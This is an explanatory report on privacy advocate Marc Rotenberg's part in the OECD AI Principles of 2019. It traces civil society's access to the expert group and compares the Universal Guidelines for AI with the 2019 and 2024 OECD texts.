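# Marc Rotenberg and the OECD AI Principles

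## What the official records show about Rotenberg's part

Marc Rotenberg is a Washington lawyer and privacy advocate who has taught information privacy law at Georgetown University since 1990. Until 2020 he led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group. In 2018 and 2019 he held a civil society seat on the expert group that did preparatory work for the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence. Forty-two countries initially signed up to the principles, and a month later the G20 leaders welcomed a text drawn from them. This makes the episode a useful case for studying how much an advocate from outside government and industry can shape an international agreement.

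### The OECD and its Recommendations

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries (36 in May 2019). Committees of government delegates prepare its formal decisions, and its Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, takes them. "OECD AI Principles" is the common name for one such decision, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

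A Recommendation is a political commitment, not a law. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, the countries behind it are expected to try to put it into practice. The OECD calls any country or body that signs up an Adherent, whether or not it is a member. An Adherent that does nothing can't be taken to court or fined, but the Council did tell its digital policy committee to monitor what Adherents do and report back after five years. In its press release on the day of adoption, the OECD (2019) also pointed out that some of its earlier non-binding texts had been influential. Its first example was the OECD Privacy Guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. That precedent gives privacy advocates good reason to care about the Recommendation's wording, even though nobody can enforce it.

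The Recommendation has two halves. The first consists of five "values-based" principles for those who build, deploy or operate AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should serve people and the natural world, and narrow inequalities
- human-centred values and fairness: those who run AI systems should respect human rights, democracy and the law
- transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and be able to contest a result that harms them
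- robustness, security and safety: a system should work as it ought to for as long as it is in use, even when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way
- accountability: those who run a system should answer for how it works

In the second half the Council makes five recommendations to governments. They should invest in AI research and development; foster a digital ecosystem for AI, meaning infrastructure and ways of sharing data and know-how; shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy systems move from research into use; build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market; and co-operate internationally. (These are the headings of 2019, some of which the OECD has since reworded.)

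### From the committee's decision to the G20

The text took a year to produce. In May 2018 the digital policy committee, then called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, agreed to form an expert group that would "scope" principles, with a view to a draft Recommendation in 2019. According to TUAC, the unions' advisory body at the OECD, national delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated experts, and the OECD invited a few more. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the group's task as contributing to both the "scope and content" of the principles, which is slightly broader than listing topics.

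The experts met four times, first in Paris on 24–25 September 2018 and again in November, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019, and finally in Dubai in February. World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate* lists the January meeting as a continued discussion of a framework of principles. The Dubai meeting, on 7–9 February, was meant to complete that discussion, according to World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting*. It seems to have done so. In *Remarks by Angel Gurría*, a speech prepared for an audience in Barcelona on 25 February, the OECD's then Secretary-General announced that the experts had "reached agreement on a set of proposed values and policies" (Gurría, 2019).

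The work then passed to governments. The digital policy committee drafted a Recommendation based on the expert group's final output document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. Pam Dixon, who directs the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, had been a member of the expert group and also attended the committee's meetings. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, Dixon (2019) thanked two bodies for making attendance at the committee possible: the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), the recognised channel for civil society groups in the OECD's digital policy work, and the Public Voice, a coalition that EPIC had set up. Civil society thus kept some access after the experts had finished, although Dixon gives no example of a change it won at the committee stage.

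The Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. All 36 members signed up to it, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

Digital economy ministers of the G20, the forum of the world's large economies, met in Japan on 8–9 June and committed themselves to a "human-centred" approach to AI under a set of G20 AI Principles. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* (2019) records that the G20 text adopts the OECD's five principles and includes guidelines for policymakers on matters such as research, investment and capacity building. In their declaration at the Osaka summit later that month, the G20 leaders "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles, drawn from" the OECD Recommendation (G20, 2024).

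Welcoming the G20 principles was a smaller step than signing the OECD Recommendation. The G20 text was separate, and welcoming it did not make a country an OECD Adherent, which is expected to follow through. The difference matters most for China and Russia, which belong to the G20 but were not among the 42 signatories. Russia had sent two people to the expert group, while China had sent none. A news item on the OECD's announcement, reposted as cur.at's *America and its economic allies have announced five “democratic” principles for AI*, contrasted the principles with China's use of AI, especially for face recognition and the surveillance of ethnic groups. Weeks later China's government joined in welcoming the G20 version. Such broad support raised the standing of the principles, but it also suggests that a government could endorse them without giving up the practices that critics objected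 to.

### Who sat on the expert group

The OECD's published list of the group's members gives the following count for each route into the group.

| Route into the group | Seats |
|---|---|
| National governments (23 countries) | 31 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business | 4 |
| Trade unions | 2 |
| Civil society, through CSISAC | 2 |
| Technical community | 1 |
| Invited experts | 13 |
| **Total** | **55** |

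Rotenberg, then EPIC's executive director, held one of the two CSISAC seats, and Suso Baleato, CSISAC's secretary, held the other. They made up less than four per cent of the group's members, while governments and the Commission supplied three-fifths.

The categories are loose. Japan gave both its seats to university professors, and New Zealand chose a lecturer. Several of the invited experts worked for companies, including Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark of OpenAI, so the group had more people from business than the four official business seats. The invited experts also included Dixon and Nicolas Miailhe of the AI Initiative, which the OECD labels as civil society. On a generous count, four of the 55 members represented civil society organisations, and two of them, Rotenberg and Dixon, ran groups that worked mainly on privacy.

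Rotenberg held none of the group's offices. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired it. The OECD names moderators for only two subgroups. Javier Juárez Mojica of Mexico's telecommunications regulator and the Slovenian researcher Marko Grobelnik moderated the one on the question "What is AI". Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA moderated the one on the life cycle of an AI system. The group's output on these two subjects is the easiest to trace into the final text, since the Recommendation opens with definitions of an "AI system" and of its "lifecycle". Rotenberg may well have spoken on both, but the published credit goes to others.

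### How civil society came to have a seat

Rotenberg saw the seat as the result of a much older campaign, which he described from the advocates' side in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation* (Rotenberg, 2018), speaking at the OECD in Paris on 19 November 2018. EPIC was founded in 1994 and soon afterwards established the Public Voice to bring civil society into decisions about the future of the internet. Encryption was one of the first issues. Justice ministries and intelligence agencies wanted to limit its use, and the Public Voice brought cryptographers and legal scholars to meet OECD members and argue against the limits. The OECD then adopted cryptography guidelines in 1997. Work on electronic commerce, cyber security and consumer protection followed.

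Until 2008 the advocates attended as guests, while business and the trade unions had held a formal place in the OECD's structure from the outset. At a ministerial conference in Seoul that year, civil society groups asked for the same status and put forward a declaration of about a dozen principles, on subjects from copyright to media pluralism. The OECD recognised CSISAC the same year. EPIC (2020) says it "helped establish" the council.

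This history comes from the people who took part in it, and a historian would want to check it against the OECD's own files. The outcome is not in doubt, because the OECD's terms of reference for expert groups list CSISAC, business, the unions and the technical community as the four stakeholder groups that may nominate experts. EPIC stayed involved after 2008. CSISAC (2019) thanked EPIC for supporting its delegations to the digital policy committee. Rotenberg sat on CSISAC's steering committee and kept that place for the next term without a ballot, because five candidates had come forward for five places. Rotenberg was therefore a leading member of a body that could nominate experts and that EPIC had helped to create. This is a real form of influence, though over who took part rather than what the principles say.

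### Did Rotenberg "help draft" the principles?

According to the American Law Institute's online biography, *Marc Rotenberg*, Rotenberg served on the expert group and "helped draft the OECD AI Principles". How accurate this is depends on what the group did, which the OECD has described in several ways. According to its May 2019 press release, the principles took shape "with guidance from" the experts. In an account of a later meeting, the OECD (2020) wrote that the group "developed a proposal that formed the basis for" the principles. In 2024 it referred to the group's "foundational work" on a "scoping proposal". These accounts give the experts different amounts of credit, but they agree that the experts made a proposal before a committee of government delegates produced and approved the legal text. Informa Connect (2019) likewise describes the committee as "in charge of developing" the Recommendation,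 with the experts in support.

Other accounts at the time were less careful. *AI Update OECD Adopts AI Policy Guidelines* (2019), written by lawyers for Inside Global Tech on the day of adoption, says that more than 50 AI experts drafted the guidelines, so the biography's wording is not peculiar to Rotenberg. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had two people in the group, but its *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* says only that they "participated". It adds that the OECD reviewed the group's proposals and developed them into the principles.

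The looser usage has some justification. The committee approved the principles only about five weeks after the Dubai meeting ended, which is not long for delegates to agree an international text unless much of it already existed. Min chaired both the expert group and the committee, and Adam Murray of the US State Department was a member of the expert group and a US delegate to the committee. Wording that the experts settled in February could easily have remained in the text approved in March.

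The OECD published the group's paper, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, as Digital Economy Paper 291 on 15 November 2019, half a year after the Recommendation was adopted, and is its named author. In the abstract, the OECD presents the work as the group's, singles out the definition of an AI system and the life-cycle framework, and adds that the work "informed" the draft Recommendation. It does not attribute the phrase, or any other wording, to an individual in the abstract or in the background note to the Recommendation. Minutes of the group's four meetings do not appear to be public. Under the OECD's 2024 rules for its later expert groups, staff record the meetings, but any summary they publish leaves out who said what unless the speaker agrees. A similar practice may explain the missing attribution, but these rules came too late to govern the 2018 group.

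The OECD's own profile, *Marc Rotenberg*, does not repeat the claim either. It credits him with helping to draft a different document, the Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil society declaration of October 2018. The profile is only one paragraph long, so the omission should not carry much weight. By contrast, CSISAC announced on the day the principles were adopted that civil society groups had "played a key role", as had EPIC's Public Voice project, but it gave no example.

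The phrase "helped draft" is fair if it means that Rotenberg belonged to a group whose proposal became the basis of the principles. It would apply equally to the group's other 54 members. The OECD's published account does not support a claim that he wrote any particular sentence of the Recommendation.

### A seat in the network of experts

Rotenberg's work with the OECD continued after it adopted the AI Principles. In July 2019 the digital policy committee decided to create a standing Network of Experts on AI to advise on putting the principles into practice. At the network's first meeting, in Paris on 26–27 February 2020, Rotenberg presented the Universal Guidelines in a session on codes of conduct, alongside speakers from Facebook, the defence company Thales and the government of Singapore. The next day Rotenberg represented CSISAC on a panel at the launch of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory,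 an online collection of national AI policies, and called the OECD "the right place to do this work" because of its commitment to both economic growth and democratic values.

When Rotenberg left EPIC that spring, a colleague, Caitriona Fitzgerald, took over EPIC's place on CSISAC's steering committee. Rotenberg then founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The OECD lists Rotenberg under that affiliation as a member of the network and of its Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy. Like the network's other groups, the expert group can advise the OECD's official bodies but cannot make decisions for them.

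## What Rotenberg and civil society asked the OECD to do

The OECD's records do not connect Rotenberg with any particular wording in the principles, but his requests to the organisation are documented from 2014 onwards, and most are dated. Nearly all the documents come from EPIC, CSISAC and the Public Voice, three groups in which Rotenberg had a leading part. They are good evidence of what these groups asked for and when, but not of what anyone said in the expert group's closed meetings or which argument persuaded a government. Some of the documents can be checked against two OECD conference summaries and one outside report of a panel.

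### From algorithmic transparency to a framework

The oldest request was for "algorithmic transparency", which EPIC (2017) explained as the principle that organisations must make public the data processes that affect individuals. Rotenberg argued for it at an OECD forum in Tokyo in 2014, saying that companies were too secretive about the personal data they collected and how they used it.

In November 2016 CSISAC took the idea to the digital policy committee. Baleato attended the committee, and Rotenberg attended its working party on security and privacy. CSISAC later wrote in *OECD Meetings* (2016) that it had been "instrumental in introducing the notion" as a way to frame AI policy.

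The OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), which covers a half-day forum on AI held for the committee that month, supports only part of this. It describes the need for transparent algorithms as one of the strongest themes of the day. However, the agenda lists no speaker from CSISAC, and IBM's representative named algorithmic transparency as one of the company's four policy priorities. Susumu Hirano, a Japanese law and policy scholar, described eight draft principles that Japan had already put to G7 ministers in April, with transparency listed first. CSISAC's members took part in the forum and may have pressed for transparency there or in committee, but others raised it too.

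Rotenberg spoke in the closing session of the OECD's next AI conference, in Paris on 26–27 October 2017. He called accountability "the cornerstone of AI policy" and warned that AI could lead to polarisation and inequality. CSISAC (2017) reported that it had urged the OECD to develop a comprehensive policy framework for AI, similar to the OECD Privacy Guidelines of 1980.

This request was not new either. Japan had modelled its eight principles on the Privacy Guidelines, and at the 2016 forum Anne Carblanc, the head of the OECD's digital economy division, had raised the possibility of a draft Council Recommendation on AI during 2018. The abstract of the OECD's 2017 conference report, *AI*, records "broad agreement" that AI called for national and international policy frameworks. Rotenberg was therefore supporting a plan that OECD staff already had in mind. How much the framework would require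 was still undecided.

### Why the Privacy Guidelines appealed

The Privacy Guidelines consist mainly of eight short principles on personal data. Organisations should, for instance, limit what they collect, state the purpose in advance, keep the data secure and let people see and challenge what is held about them. The OECD's thirty-year review, *The Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2011), describes how several countries wrote these non-binding principles into law. Australia based the eleven principles of its 1988 Privacy Act directly on them, and New Zealand's 1993 act elaborates on several. In Canada, a committee of business, government, union and civil society representatives used them as the starting point for a model code, which then became part of a statute. Japan, South Korea and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, most of whose members are outside the OECD, also drew on them.

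For an advocacy group with no vote in the OECD Council, this was a possible route to enforceable rights.

The precedent has limits, some of which the OECD acknowledges. The Privacy Guidelines had the most influence in countries that had no privacy law in 1980, and more than a third of the 24 members already had one. Their effect on the European Union's data protection directive is "less clear". In the United States, the Department of Commerce wrote to 750 corporations urging them to adopt the guidelines, but privacy law continued to develop sector by sector. As late as December 2018, the *New York Times* published Rotenberg's "America Needs a Privacy Law", which the Center for AI and Digital Policy lists in its *Commentaries*.

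The Privacy Guidelines were also a compromise between protecting privacy and keeping data moving between countries. Governments feared that conflicting privacy laws would obstruct this flow, so the guidelines discourage them from creating more obstacles than privacy requires. Rotenberg accepted both aims, and in 2018 he praised the guidelines for promoting economic development as well as protecting fundamental rights.

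One difference Rotenberg saw with AI was that there was less time to prepare. At the OECD in February 2020, he observed that more than a decade had passed between the Privacy Guidelines and the modern internet, and said "we don't have that time" with AI (CSISAC, *AI Challenges Need to be Addressed*, 2020). The OECD had adopted its AI principles by then, but Rotenberg had already asked in 2018 for guidelines "at the outset".

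### The twelve Universal Guidelines for AI

The Public Voice published the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels on 23 October 2018, during the annual international conference of data protection commissioners. Civil society now had its own text to offer. The twelve guidelines consist of two rights, eight obligations and two prohibitions.

| Type | Guideline | What it requires |
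|---|---|---|
| Right | Transparency | People can learn the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques behind it |
| Right | Human determination | A person makes the final determination |
| Obligation | Identification | The public knows which institution is responsible for a system |
| Obligation | Fairness | Systems do not reflect unfair bias or make impermissible discriminatory decisions |
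| Obligation | Assessment and accountability | Institutions evaluate a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and take responsibility for its decisions |
| Obligation | Accuracy, reliability and validity | Institutions ensure all three in the decisions a system makes |
| Obligation | Data quality | Institutions establish where data came from and assure its quality and relevance |
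| Obligation | Public safety | Institutions assess the risks of systems that control physical devices, and put safety controls in place |
| Obligation | Cybersecurity | Institutions secure systems against attack |
| Obligation | Termination | An institution shuts down its system if human control is no longer possible |
| Prohibition | Secret profiling | No institution runs a secret profiling system |
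| Prohibition | Unitary scoring | No national government keeps a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents |

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) acknowledges that much of this was familiar from data protection law and earlier statements on AI ethics. Four of the guidelines were more distinctive, and the memorandum briefly argues for each.

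**Human determination.** The coalition wanted to keep people, not machines, responsible for automated decisions. It conceded that a human decision can't precede every automated one, as with a self-driving car. In such cases, the right means that a person must assess the outcome when the system fails. The guideline's own wording is much broader, giving everyone the right to a final determination by a person. A government that adopted that wording without the memorandum would be promising something the coalition thought impractical in many cases.

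**Secret profiling.** An AI system typically holds a great deal of information about a person who may not know who operates it. Secrecy makes that imbalance worse and prevents independent scrutiny. Objections to such secrecy have a long history in privacy policy. In 1973 a US government committee proposed, as the first of its "fair information practices", that the existence of a record-keeping system on individuals should never be secret.

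A unitary score is a single number that a government assigns to a person and uses for many purposes. Data protection law already discourages universal identifiers, which allow an organisation to link a person's records from different parts of life. The coalition considered a universal score worse because it also determines in advance how the person will fare in each part. The coalition would prohibit only national governments from using such scores. It saw some risk of similar scores in the private sector, but thought that competition and regulation might restrain a company, while nothing comparable would restrain a state. This is the weakest step in the argument, since courts and elections can restrain governments, and a dominant company may face little competition.

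The coalition said an institution must terminate an AI system it can no longer control, because AI systems must remain under human control. It called this obligation "the ultimate statement of accountability".

According to the memorandum, the central purpose of the assessment obligation is to decide whether an institution should set up a system at all, and a project with substantial risks "should not move forward".

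### What changed between the draft and the final text

Two weeks before publication, the Public Voice invited comments on a draft dated 9 October 2018. Its "Prohibition on National Scoring" would bar any national government from keeping "a score on its citizens or residents". Read literally, this would outlaw a tax office's estimate of which returns are likely to be fraudulent. The final version prohibits only a "general-purpose" score. The change made the demand easier for governments to accept and brought it closer to the danger the coalition had in mind, but it also allowed any number of separate scores, each with its own official purpose.

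The termination clause changed less obviously. The draft requires an institution to shut down a system "if it will lose control" of it, which means acting in advance. The final text requires a shutdown once human control "is no longer possible". By then it may be too late to shut anything down, so the earlier wording seems more useful.

The coalition also dropped its demands that decisions be replicable and that nobody reuse data beyond the purpose for which it was collected. Dropping the second is surprising for privacy advocates, because limits on reuse are central to the Privacy Guidelines. In return, the final text added a duty to evaluate a system before deploying it. The memorandum does not explain these changes.

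### Taking the guidelines to the OECD

On 17 October, between the expert group's first and second meetings, CSISAC invited its members to sign the guidelines. In its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), CSISAC also announced that it planned to use them as the "main reference" for its own AI work and would propose adding them to the references behind the OECD's policy. This is the clearest evidence that civil society meant the guidelines to influence the Recommendation, but it does not show what CSISAC's two representatives later did with them in the expert group.

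Rotenberg presented them himself in his Paris speech of 19 November to the OECD's Global Strategy Group, which brings together senior officials from member countries. He could therefore address governments directly while the expert group was still working.

Rotenberg began his case on AI by arguing for public participation, saying that a country's AI policy "should not be based simply on the views of government and industry". He gave an example from the United States, where EPIC and several scientific and computing organisations had pressed the White House science office to take public comments on the national AI research plan, and the office did so.

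He then asked for guidelines to protect democratic values and human rights, and described them as "red lines" that nobody should cross "whatever the promised benefits". He was using the term loosely. Fairness and data quality are standards for an institution to meet while it uses AI, and only the two prohibitions rule out a use altogether. (The termination obligation comes close, but it depends on something going wrong first.)

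Rotenberg called the ban on unitary scoring "perhaps the most important principle". To show the danger, he quoted the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who described China's social credit system as tracking how people behave on trains and whether they pay their bills. He warned that other governments would find it "too easy" to adopt such systems and that "the logic of the technology will almost require it".

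He gave too little support for this last claim, and no example of an OECD member that kept such a score. He also cited a Pew Research Center survey which found that most Americans favoured limits on criminal risk assessments, automated résumé screening and financial scoring. These are single-purpose scores, often kept by private organisations, so the guidelines on transparency, fairness and human determination would affect them, but the ban he ranked highest would not.

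EPIC reported that Rotenberg had urged OECD member countries to endorse the Universal Guidelines. In the written speech, he recommends them as an answer to what a national AI policy should address, but does not explicitly ask countries to endorse them. He may have added that request when he spoke. More than 200 experts and 50 non-governmental organisations had signed the guidelines within a month.

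Rotenberg spoke at the OECD again on 11 March 2019, at its Going Digital Summit, three days before the digital policy committee met to approve the draft Recommendation. According to EPIC (2019), he called for a "bold" framework that would safeguard fundamental rights. An outside account, Digital Watch's *Going digital, stakeholder session* (2019), reports milder remarks about transparency, accountability and protecting privacy without hampering services. It does not mention prohibitions, but a short summary of a 45-minute panel with four speakers could easily have left them out.

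In April he returned to red lines in a letter to the *New York Times*, "The Battle Over Artificial Intelligence". (CAIDP dates it to 16 April, while EPIC lists it under 19 April.) He wrote that the United States must work with other democracies "to establish red lines for certain A.I. applications". By then the committee had already approved its draft. On the day the OECD adopted the principles, EPIC quoted the same passage in *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) as a reminder that there was "much more to be done".

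### What the trade unions wanted

The trade unions, which also sat on the expert group, agreed with CSISAC on many points. After the 2017 conference, CSISAC found that the remarks of Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC reflected many of its own views, including the need for human control of AI. TUAC (2017) likewise wanted the OECD to work on ethical and operational standards.

The overlap is clearest in the priorities that TUAC published while the expert group was meeting. TUAC called for "human-in-command" requirements, including a right of explanation, which correspond roughly to the first two Universal Guidelines. It also wanted good-quality data, audits for bias and security risks, and mandatory testing. Because both groups asked for much the same things on these points, it is hard to credit either one alone with the result.

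The Universal Guidelines and the unions differed over who should exercise control. If an employer bought software that assigns shifts, the Universal Guidelines would let an employee ask for the basis of a decision and have a person make the final one. The unions wanted the workforce to have a say before the software arrived. In *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”*, its statement on the adopted principles, TUAC asked that workers and their representatives negotiate the goals of the technology "from the very beginning", with stronger rights to bargain and to share in company decisions. It also wanted money for retraining and for workers whose jobs AI changed, and a fair division of productivity gains. The Universal Guidelines do not cover these subjects, but they ban secret profiling and unitary scoring, which TUAC's list does not.

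UNI Global Union, the service workers' federation that shared the union seats with TUAC, had written ten principles for unions to put into collective agreements. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the federation also called for a global convention on ethical AI. A collective agreement can bind an employer without new legislation, so unions had a way to enforce their principles that privacy advocates lacked.

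## Which civil society demands appear in the OECD text

Three of the twelve Universal Guidelines appear in the 2019 Recommendation with their substance intact. Five appear in a weaker form, and four are missing. The OECD's 2024 revision added a weak version of one of the missing four, the duty to shut down a system that nobody can control. Neither version prohibits secret profiling or unitary scoring, although Rotenberg had told governments that the ban on scoring was perhaps the most important guideline.

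The table compares the Public Voice coalition's guidelines with the 2019 OECD text and the OECD text now in force. "AI actors" is the OECD's term for the organisations and people who play an active part in building, deploying or running AI. The coalition mostly wrote "must" and the OECD "should", but that difference runs throughout the OECD text, which is non-binding, so the verdicts are based only on content.

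| Demand | 2019 wording | Current wording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency: a right to know the factors, logic and techniques behind a decision | People "adversely affected" can challenge an outcome, using plain information on "the factors, and the logic" | Everyone affected gets plain information on data sources, "factors, processes and/or logic", but only "where feasible and useful" | Weakened |
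| Human determination: a right to a final decision by a person | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" | Safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight" | Weakened |
| Identification: the public knows which institution is responsible | People know when they are dealing with an AI system; no duty to name the institution | Same | Absent |
| Fairness: no unfair bias or impermissible discrimination | AI actors respect equality and fairness, and manage the risk of bias | Same, but the risk is now "harmful bias" | Present |
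| Assessment and accountability: evaluate before deploying, and answer for decisions | Risk management at each phase; accountability for "proper functioning" | Same, with co-operation between AI actors, suppliers and users | Weakened |
| Accuracy, reliability and validity of decisions | Systems are robust and "function appropriately" | Same | Weakened |
| Data quality: known origin, good quality, relevance | AI actors can trace the datasets used | Same, and data sources are among the things to explain | Weakened |
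| Public safety: assess and control physical risks | No "unreasonable safety risk" | No unreasonable safety or security risk | Present |
| Cybersecurity: secure systems against attack | Systems are secure; AI actors manage digital security risks | Same | Present |
| No secret profiling | No prohibition; privacy is a value to respect | No prohibition; privacy is also in the principle's heading | Absent |
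| No unitary scoring by national governments | No prohibition | No prohibition | Absent |
| Termination: shut down a system beyond human control | A remark that the decision to retire a system may come at any point in its operation | Mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or decommission a system | Absent in 2019, weakened now |

A few of these classifications are debatable. A strict reader could count the accuracy demand as absent, since a system can "function appropriately" and still make many mistakes. The identification demand could count as weakened on a more generous reading, because the coalition also wanted people to know that they were dealing with an AI system, which the OECD text covers.

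The OECD went further than the coalition on safety, because its principle applies to every AI system and not only to those that control physical devices. Its position on assessment is weaker than the coalition's, since it wants AI actors to manage risks from the planning stage onwards but never states that a bad assessment result should end the project.

### From human determination to human oversight

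The phrase "human determination" is the closest match between the two documents, but the demand is much weaker in the OECD text. The Universal Guidelines make it a right of every individual, while the 2019 Recommendation gives it as an example of a safeguard. The words "such as" allow an organisation to choose a different safeguard, and "capacity" requires only that a person be able to decide.

Suppose a benefits agency's software rejects a claim. The guideline entitles the claimant to a decision by an official. Under the 2019 principle, the agency could answer that it audits the software every year and considers that safeguard appropriate. The coalition had already softened this demand in its explanatory memorandum by accepting human review after a failure, so the OECD's version departs less from the memorandum than from the guideline.

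In 2024 the OECD replaced the phrase with "human agency and oversight". Someone who oversees a system may monitor thousands of decisions and intervene in only a few, which is very different from deciding each case. The OECD (2024) proposed the new phrase in a report to its Council, in a passage about the misuse of AI, and did not explain there why it was removing "determination". "Human agency and oversight" is also the first requirement in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in 2019. The OECD may have taken the phrase from those guidelines.

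### Explanations "where feasible and useful"

In *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) judged the amendments to the human rights principle substantial and those to the other principles minor, but this understates the changes to transparency.

In 2019 the OECD wanted everyone affected by an AI system to be able to understand the outcome, but it reserved information about the factors and logic behind it for people who had been harmed by the outcome and wished to challenge it. Under the 2024 text, everyone affected should get this information, along with the sources of the data, but AI actors need to provide it only "where feasible and useful", and "and/or" lets them give the factors without the logic. (Giardini and Fritz describe the opposite change, but the two texts are clear.) People harmed by an outcome should still get information that enables them to challenge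 it, though the OECD no longer specifies what that information must contain.

A more general condition has applied to the whole principle since 2019: the information must be "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. Some such condition is sensible. A film recommendation doesn't call for the same explanation as a refused mortgage. But consider a bank whose lending model is so complex that nobody can say why it rejected an applicant. The Public Voice conceded in its memorandum that an individual might be unable to interpret a particular decision, but insisted that an explanation must be possible. On that view the bank should not use the model. Under the OECD text it can use the model and reply that current methods do not allow a better explanation. (The condition can also work against the bank, whose excuse will expire as those methods improve.)

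The organisation running the system decides what "appropriate" means unless a government passes a law, because the Recommendation does not assign that decision to anyone. Under a statute, regulators and courts would gradually settle the meaning. The OECD attached none of these conditions to the general duty to respect human rights and democratic values, but it attached at least one to each of the practical duties that would put that general duty into effect: providing safeguards, informing people, keeping records and managing risk.

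### Termination and the revisions of 2023 and 2024

The first revision, in November 2023, changed only the definition of an AI system. The OECD dropped the condition that humans define a system's objectives, and added "content" to the list of outputs so that the definition would clearly cover generative AI.

The revision of May 2024 was broader. The OECD added misinformation, intellectual property and environmental sustainability, moved record-keeping and risk management under accountability, and put privacy into the heading of the human rights principle. It also added the clause on overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems, which applies when a system risks causing "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". That could happen long before anyone loses control of the system. In that respect the clause improves on the final Universal Guidelines, which require a shutdown only once control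 is no longer possible. But the coalition demanded that the institution terminate the system, while the OECD asks only that somebody be able to.

In its 2024 report the OECD traced the clause to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. That passage does not mention the Universal Guidelines, which had included a termination duty since 2018. The OECD credited nobody for the change from "bias" to "harmful bias." The coalition had argued in 2018 that all automated systems reflect some bias and that the problem is unfair decisions, and the OECD reached much the same view in 2024.

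Nothing published connects Rotenberg with either revision. To prepare the 2024 report, the OECD sent a questionnaire to the delegates of its Working Party on AI Governance. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's list of its own statements includes comments to the OECD on classifying AI systems in June 2021 and on AI risks in October 2024, but none on the revision. Rotenberg belonged to the steering group for a separate OECD report, *AI, data governance, and privacy* (2024), which the digital policy committee approved seven weeks after the revision. Rotenberg may also have commented informally on the revision as a member of the OECD's network of experts.

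### Does similar wording show influence?

The best evidence that the 2019 text borrowed from civil society is the phrase "human determination", which was not the usual expression. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation uses "human intervention", and the unions wanted "human-in-command" requirements. The phrase quite likely reached the Recommendation through CSISAC, which planned to use the Universal Guidelines as its main reference, although no published draft appears to show who proposed it.

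The passages on transparency seem to match more closely, but the two groups could have arrived at similar wording separately by drawing on the EU regulation. Both documents refer to the "basis" of a decision, and both list "factors" before "logic". The regulation already entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions and let them contest the result. The OECD text also has "meaningful information", "logic" and a chance to challenge the outcome. In its memorandum, the Public Voice named the regulation among several privacy laws that contain elements of its own transparency principle. Some ideas may even have passed from the OECD to the Public Voice, since the memorandum's references include the OECD's own work on AI and Japan's guidelines for AI research.

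Such language was available from many other sources. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) collected 27 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and non-profit groups. *From What to How* (2019) put the number of such documents at more than 70 in three years, and described the OECD's values and recommendations as "not new". In *AI principles and practice*, lawyers at Allen & Overy saw the themes of the EU expert group's guidelines in the OECD text.

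The OECD text also contains provisions similar to trade union demands. UNI Global Union wanted workers to be informed about AI-based decisions that affect their tasks, income, health and safety, and the OECD asks AI actors to tell people when they are dealing with AI, "including in the workplace". The 2019 text also uses the union terms "social dialogue" and "fair transition" in relation to workers, neither of which appears in the Universal Guidelines.

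Demands that few others were making are a better test of the Universal Guidelines' influence on the OECD Recommendation than shared vocabulary. If the Guidelines had been a main source, some of their more unusual demands should have appeared in the Recommendation. The bans on secret profiling and unitary scoring do not appear, and neither does the termination duty. Several groups had made most of the demands that do appear, with "human determination" as the one real exception.

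CSISAC had also planned to propose adding the Universal Guidelines to the references for the OECD's policy. The 2019 preamble names nine earlier OECD texts, including the Privacy Guidelines and the cryptography guidelines over which the Public Voice had campaigned in the 1990s, but mentions outside work only generally, as that of "non-governmental fora". If CSISAC made the proposal, the OECD did not adopt it in the preamble.

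### The claim of a "key role"

CSISAC's *OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019), published on the day of adoption, claimed a "key role" for civil society. Six months later, Valeria Milanes, a member of CSISAC's steering committee, made a more modest claim at an Internet Governance Forum session. Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports her as saying that initiatives such as the Universal Guidelines had contributed to international discussions and that the OECD text reflected the key principles. The comparison supports her point about the OECD text for most of the guidelines, but not for the prohibitions.

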